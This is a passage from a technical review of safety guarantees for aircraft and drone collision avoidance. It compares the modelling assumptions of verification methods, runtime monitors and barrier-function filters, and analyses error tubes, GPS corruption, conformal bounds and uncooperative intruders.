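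## Model errors, sensor noise and uncooperative aircraft

Loos and colleagues' proof holds only if every aircraft follows the same rule and flies as the model predicts. Every other guarantee described so far has similar conditions, and researchers disagree about how much such guarantees are worth on a real aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider the need for an accurate model too burdensome, because conventional control theory needs one too. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, however, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) argue that methods based on control barrier functions often require known dynamics and the aircraft's true state, and that these assumptions fail when GPS is unreliable.

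The table shows what each approach assumes.

| Approach | Aircraft motion | Sensing | Delay | Other aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward search on ACAS Xu (Bak and Tran) | Constant speed, exact turn rates | Perfect | None | One, flying straight |
| Forward analysis of HorizontalCAS | Fixed speed, turn rate within 0.2 degrees per second | Perfect | None | One, turning at up to 0.2 degrees per second |
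| Forward analysis of VerticalCAS | Acceleration within set limits | Perfect | None, or three seconds with a rule against second reversals | One, in level flight |
| APL fallback controller | No turns | Noise within set limits | Pilot up to five seconds late | One, not turning |
| Safety net | Not covered | Measured state taken as correct | Not covered | Not covered |
| Black-Box Simplex on F-16s (Mehmood and colleagues) | Detailed model without gusts | Perfect | Commands take effect on schedule | All obey one decision module |
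| F-16 flight filter (Singletary and colleagues) | Simplified model without wind | State taken as exact | Simple lag in each control | None |
| Simulated risk estimates | Random accelerations | Random noise | Depends on the simulator | Drawn from an encounter model |

Only the APL controller's proof covers sensor noise and a slow pilot together, and it does so by ruling out turns. Simulation has the most realistic assumptions but gives no guarantee for any particular encounter.

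### From a predicted path to a growing tube

If the disturbance in the Black-Box Simplex model is always zero, a plan leads to exactly one future, so a single simulation is enough to check the plan completely.

With disturbances, the same plan can lead to many possible trajectories. Even if a gust could take only two values in each two-second step, a one-minute plan would have $2^{30}$ possible trajectories, or about a billion. Real gusts take a continuous range of values, so no finite number of simulations can cover every case. The decision module therefore has to compute a set that contains every possible position at each moment. Over time, these sets form a tube around the predicted path.

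Suppose an aircraft's initial position is wrong by at most $p$, its velocity by at most $e$, and its acceleration by at most $a$ throughout the plan. After $T$ seconds, the tube's radius is

$$r(T)=p+eT+\tfrac12 aT^2$$

The last term soon becomes the largest. An unmodelled acceleration of 0.5 feet per second squared, less than 2 percent of gravity, puts an aircraft 900 feet from its predicted position after a minute.

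As in the robots' set-based check, the tube keeps growing because a fixed list of commands cannot correct for drift. A controller that steered the aircraft back to its planned track could keep the tube narrow, but the check would then have to model that controller too.

### How much error a 1,500-foot separation absorbs

If each of two aircraft has a velocity error of up to $e$ feet per second, the distance between them can be wrong by $2eT$ after $T$ seconds. In most of the F-16 tests, the decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet, and the limit for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is 500 feet. For a closest approach after 60 seconds, the margin runs out when

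$$1500-2e\cdot 60=500 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e\approx 8.3\text{ feet per second}$$

A speed error of about 5 knots, or 1 percent of the F-16s' speed, can put an F-16 500 feet from its predicted position after a minute. A heading error of 0.6 degrees or a turn-rate error of 0.02 degrees per second has the same effect.

This is the worst case, in which both errors push the aircraft towards each other for the whole minute. A steady wind that carries both aircraft along equally doesn't change the distance between them. Random errors of 8.3 feet per second that vary independently each second would typically move each aircraft only about 65 feet. Persistent errors, such as those from a miscalibrated sensor, are the dangerous ones.

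Engineers can plan for a larger separation, but the decision module will then reject more plans. In the earlier head-on encounter, both aircraft fly at 600 feet per second and the ownship escapes with a strong right turn. The table shows the shortest distance at which the ownship can begin that turn and still pass the check.

| Velocity error per aircraft (ft/s) | Planned separation for 60 seconds (ft) | Latest start of the turn (ft apart) |
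|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 6,800 |
| 2 | 740 | 8,300 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| 8.3 | 1,500 | 11,800 |
| 12.5 | 2,000 | 13,600 |
| 20 | 2,900 | 16,500 |

In the earlier four-cycle example, the accepted plans left about 880 and 815 feet between the aircraft. If the required separation had been 1,100 feet, the module would have rejected both, and the initial plan would not have qualified as safe either.

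In a group, larger margins also take up more of the airspace. A velocity error of 50 feet per second would require 6,500 feet between aircraft. The radius of the ring of 15 F-16s would then be 35 percent of the starting circle's, up from 8 percent. At a ratio of about 30 percent, the 11 robots mostly failed to cross without command blending.

A margin that grows along the plan wastes less space than a fixed one. In the head-on encounter, the aircraft pass each other after six to ten seconds, so the module doesn't need a full minute's margin by then. With a velocity error $e$ of 8.3 feet per second, requiring $500+2et$ feet at each time $t$ lets the ownship begin its turn at about 7,500 feet instead of 11,800. After the aircraft have passed, the predicted distance has to grow faster than $2e$, or about 17 feet per second, to stay larger than the tube indefinitely. If an acceleration error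 persists, no constant separation speed is enough, because the tube grows at an increasing rate.

### Barrier functions on a real F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested their safety filter on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to test experimental flight software. They completed 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. To their knowledge, this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits.

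The filter mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup manoeuvre now. Far from any limit, $h$ is large, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the boundary, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup takes over completely. The constant $\beta$ determines how early the filter intervenes.

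| Limit | Pilot's actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, demanding far more than 4 g | Measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Both limits held, with a mild up-and-down oscillation |
| Geofence, a boundary around restricted airspace | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the boundary |
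| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once in a shallow descent | Both held, with a bank of about 60 degrees |
| Geofence, altitude and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | Geofence and altitude held, load slightly exceeded |

A model error caused the load overshoots. The filter enforced this limit only by capping the commanded load, which would have been enough if the aircraft had responded with the simple lag in the model. The real actuators are more complicated, so the measured load briefly exceeded the cap. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better actuator model. They count all 14 test points as successes, so their criterion evidently allows small violations.

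The model, which has eight variables, also treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind and the angle of attack. The filter did not control airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The filter also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor.

These flights are good evidence that a filter with a simplified model can keep a real aircraft inside fixed boundaries. The filter recalculates from the measured state throughout the flight, so errors have little time to build up. A Black-Box decision module also checks new plans regularly, but if every new plan fails the check, the aircraft has to rely on a prediction that may be a minute old. The flights did not test this case.

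The 14 test points did not involve a neural controller or a second aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding nearby aircraft to future work. Even if the test points had been independent random trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

### False positions from GPS

In the VISTA tests, the main source of error was the aircraft model. Small delivery drones also face position errors. They rely on GPS and broadcast their positions to each other, so a GPS fault can affect both a drone's estimate of its own position and the positions it receives from its neighbours. Zongo and colleagues cite errors of 10 to 60 metres from signals reflected between tall buildings. They also cite field demonstrations in which spoofing, or feeding a receiver false signals, succeeded in 5 to 40 percent of attempts.

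One study trained a network to keep drones apart by changing their speed, even when their observations contain errors. In each one-second step, there is a probability $R$ that an adversary corrupts a drone's observations. It can shift each position coordinate by up to 60 metres, each speed by 2 metres per second and each heading by 5 degrees.

Finding the most harmful shift would normally require a search at every step. Zongo and colleagues replace it with a formula:

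$$\text{corrupted observation}=S-\kappa\odot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla V(S))$$

where $S$ is the true state, $\kappa$ contains the maximum shifts, and $V$ is a network's estimate of how well the flight will go from that state. The sign of the gradient shows whether raising a quantity would improve or worsen the estimate. The adversary moves each quantity by its maximum in the direction that makes the estimate worse ($\odot$ means that this happens separately for each quantity). The formula is exact if $V$ changes linearly within the permitted range, and otherwise an approximation.

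The simulated drones flew two routes of about 10 kilometres each, which cross once and later merge. An NMAC again means coming within 100 metres. The results are averages over 100 episodes.

| Policy | Corruption rate up to which NMACs stay near zero | NMACs per episode at a rate of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 25% | about 18 |
| Training with the adversary | about 35% | about 5 |

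Training with the adversary clearly helps, and it did not make the policy worse when GPS worked normally. But even zero NMACs in 100 episodes would be compatible with a true NMAC rate of about 3 percent per episode. The comparison also didn't include any other robust training method, so a simpler one, such as adding random noise during training, might work just as well.

The study's formal bound concerns the policy's expected score, which combines penalties for NMACs, for flying too close and for changing speed. If $B$ measures how much the policy's choices differ between true and corrupted observations, the expected loss from corruption is at most

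$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $Q_{\max}$ the largest possible size of a score. The bound does not limit the number of collisions, and it can easily be too loose to say anything. With the study's $\gamma$ of 0.99, a corruption rate of 35 percent and a $B$ of 0.01, for example, it allows a loss of 4.9 times $Q_{\max}$. Two scores of size at most $Q_{\max}$ cannot differ by more than twice that amount in any case.

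Both the bound and the simulation assume that each second's corruption is independent of the last. At a rate of 35 percent, ten corrupted observations in a row would occur only about once in 36,000 ten-second periods. A real spoofer can imitate the true signal and then pull the reported position away slowly enough for the motion to look plausible. Every observation during such an attack is false. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

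A runtime monitor that uses the same GPS data would not solve this problem. With a 60-metre error in both coordinates, each drone can be 85 metres from its reported position, so two drones in the same place could appear 170 metres apart. To guarantee 100 metres of separation, a decision module would have to keep the reported positions at least 270 metres apart. Even that margin would not be enough if the reported positions were slowly pulled beyond the 60-metre error, so the monitor needs an independent sensor, such as radar or a camera.

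### Computing the tube in flight

Online reachability computes the tube during flight, and it already works for small vehicles. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, used it to monitor a one-tenth-scale model racing car. Their algorithm encloses the car's possible states over the next second in a chain of boxes. It has 25 milliseconds to do this, and if time remains, it halves the time step and starts again to get a tighter tube.

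The car's model has four variables, and a one-second plan is enough because the car can stop within that time at its top test speed of 1.5 metres per second. An aircraft cannot stop, so it needs a much longer plan, over which the boxes become too loose. Suppose a tool describes the intruder's position relative to the ownship's nose. When the ownship turns at 3 degrees per second, the set of possible positions rotates by 3 degrees every second. An upright box must be 5 percent wider to contain the previous box after this rotation. After 60 such steps the box is almost 20 times as wide, although the set of possible positions has not grown.

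Zonotopes avoid this error because they can be rotated exactly. But nonlinear motion also bends the set, and a zonotope has flat sides, so it must be larger than the bent set to enclose it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes how these errors accumulate and notes that the methods with the tightest results are usually too slow to run in flight. On a small onboard processor, it is difficult even to guarantee that the calculation finishes on time.

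*PRREACH* (2025) gives some idea of the computing time. Its method uses reachable sets to compute a new controller for a drone in trouble, which took between 8 and 53 seconds on average, depending on the hazard, and up to almost 400 seconds in wind. For hazards that take too long, the method can use a controller computed before the flight. Checking a given plan should be much quicker than finding a controller, but the F-16s' decision module has only two seconds.

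Engineers may not need to analyze all 240 variables of the 15-aircraft test together, because once the commands are fixed, no aircraft's motion affects another's. They could instead compute 15 separate tubes with 16 variables each and check that the tubes stay far enough apart. This method would ignore the fact that aircraft share some disturbances, such as a steady wind, so it would require more space between them than necessary. Even one tube, with 16 nonlinear variables over a minute of flight, would be hard to compute in two seconds.

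### Measuring the error

A tube is reliable only if the error bounds used to compute it are reliable. Musau and colleagues fitted a model of their car to recorded drives and checked it against six more. They then replaced the model's constants with ranges and added disturbances to speed and heading. The fit was close on average, but the average error does not bound the largest possible error.

Conformal prediction derives a bound directly from recorded errors. Engineers take the largest prediction error from each of, say, 999 flights and sort these errors from smallest to largest. The 990th value then bounds the largest error of a new flight with a probability of at least 99 percent, if that flight comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applies the method to a simulated F-16 avoiding the ground (STL is a formal language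 for requirements that involve time). A neural network predicts the aircraft's altitude, and the error bounds get wider the further ahead it predicts.

This method needs no model of the aircraft's dynamics, but its guarantee is probabilistic and does not cover every disturbance. A bound that fails at most once in a million flights would require about a million recorded flights. Unusual weather or a damaged aircraft would also fall outside the recorded conditions, and a backup plan is most likely to be needed in those situations.

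### When the intruder does not cooperate

An aircraft that the decision module does not control would have to enter the model as a disturbance, which can be far larger than the errors discussed so far. An intruder flying at 600 feet per second and turning at up to 1 degree per second, the limit in the HorizontalCAS design model, can be about 520 feet to either side of its predicted track after 10 seconds, 4,600 feet after 30 seconds and 17,000 feet after a minute. A velocity error of 8.3 feet per second would take a minute to produce about the same deviation as 10 seconds of turning.

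One response is to assume that the intruder behaves sensibly. Musau and colleagues assume that other cars hold their speed and direction for the next second. This is reasonable over such a short time, since even the turning aircraft would be only about 5 feet off its track. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly as wingman to another aircraft, with a safety filter and a human pilot ready to take over. The system has to stay safe only for "reasonable lead aircraft dynamics". That assumption suits a scripted test, but an unknown aircraft may not satisfy it.

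The opposite response is to plan for the worst case. If a fixed one-minute plan has to be safe whatever the intruder does, the module must keep the ownship miles from the intruder and will reject almost every plan in busy airspace. Treating the encounter as a game is less restrictive, because the ownship can respond to what the intruder has done so far. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) uses the game approach. A proof for the game must show that the ownship has a safe reply to every move the intruder is permitted to make, so a single stored list of commands is not enough.

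Even a perfect avoidance strategy cannot guarantee safety against every intruder. Bak and Tran point out that a collision avoidance system can be unsafe if the intruder is faster than the ownship and manoeuvres to hit it. Any guarantee therefore has to assume limits on the intruder's speed, turn rate or intentions, which the ownship cannot enforce.
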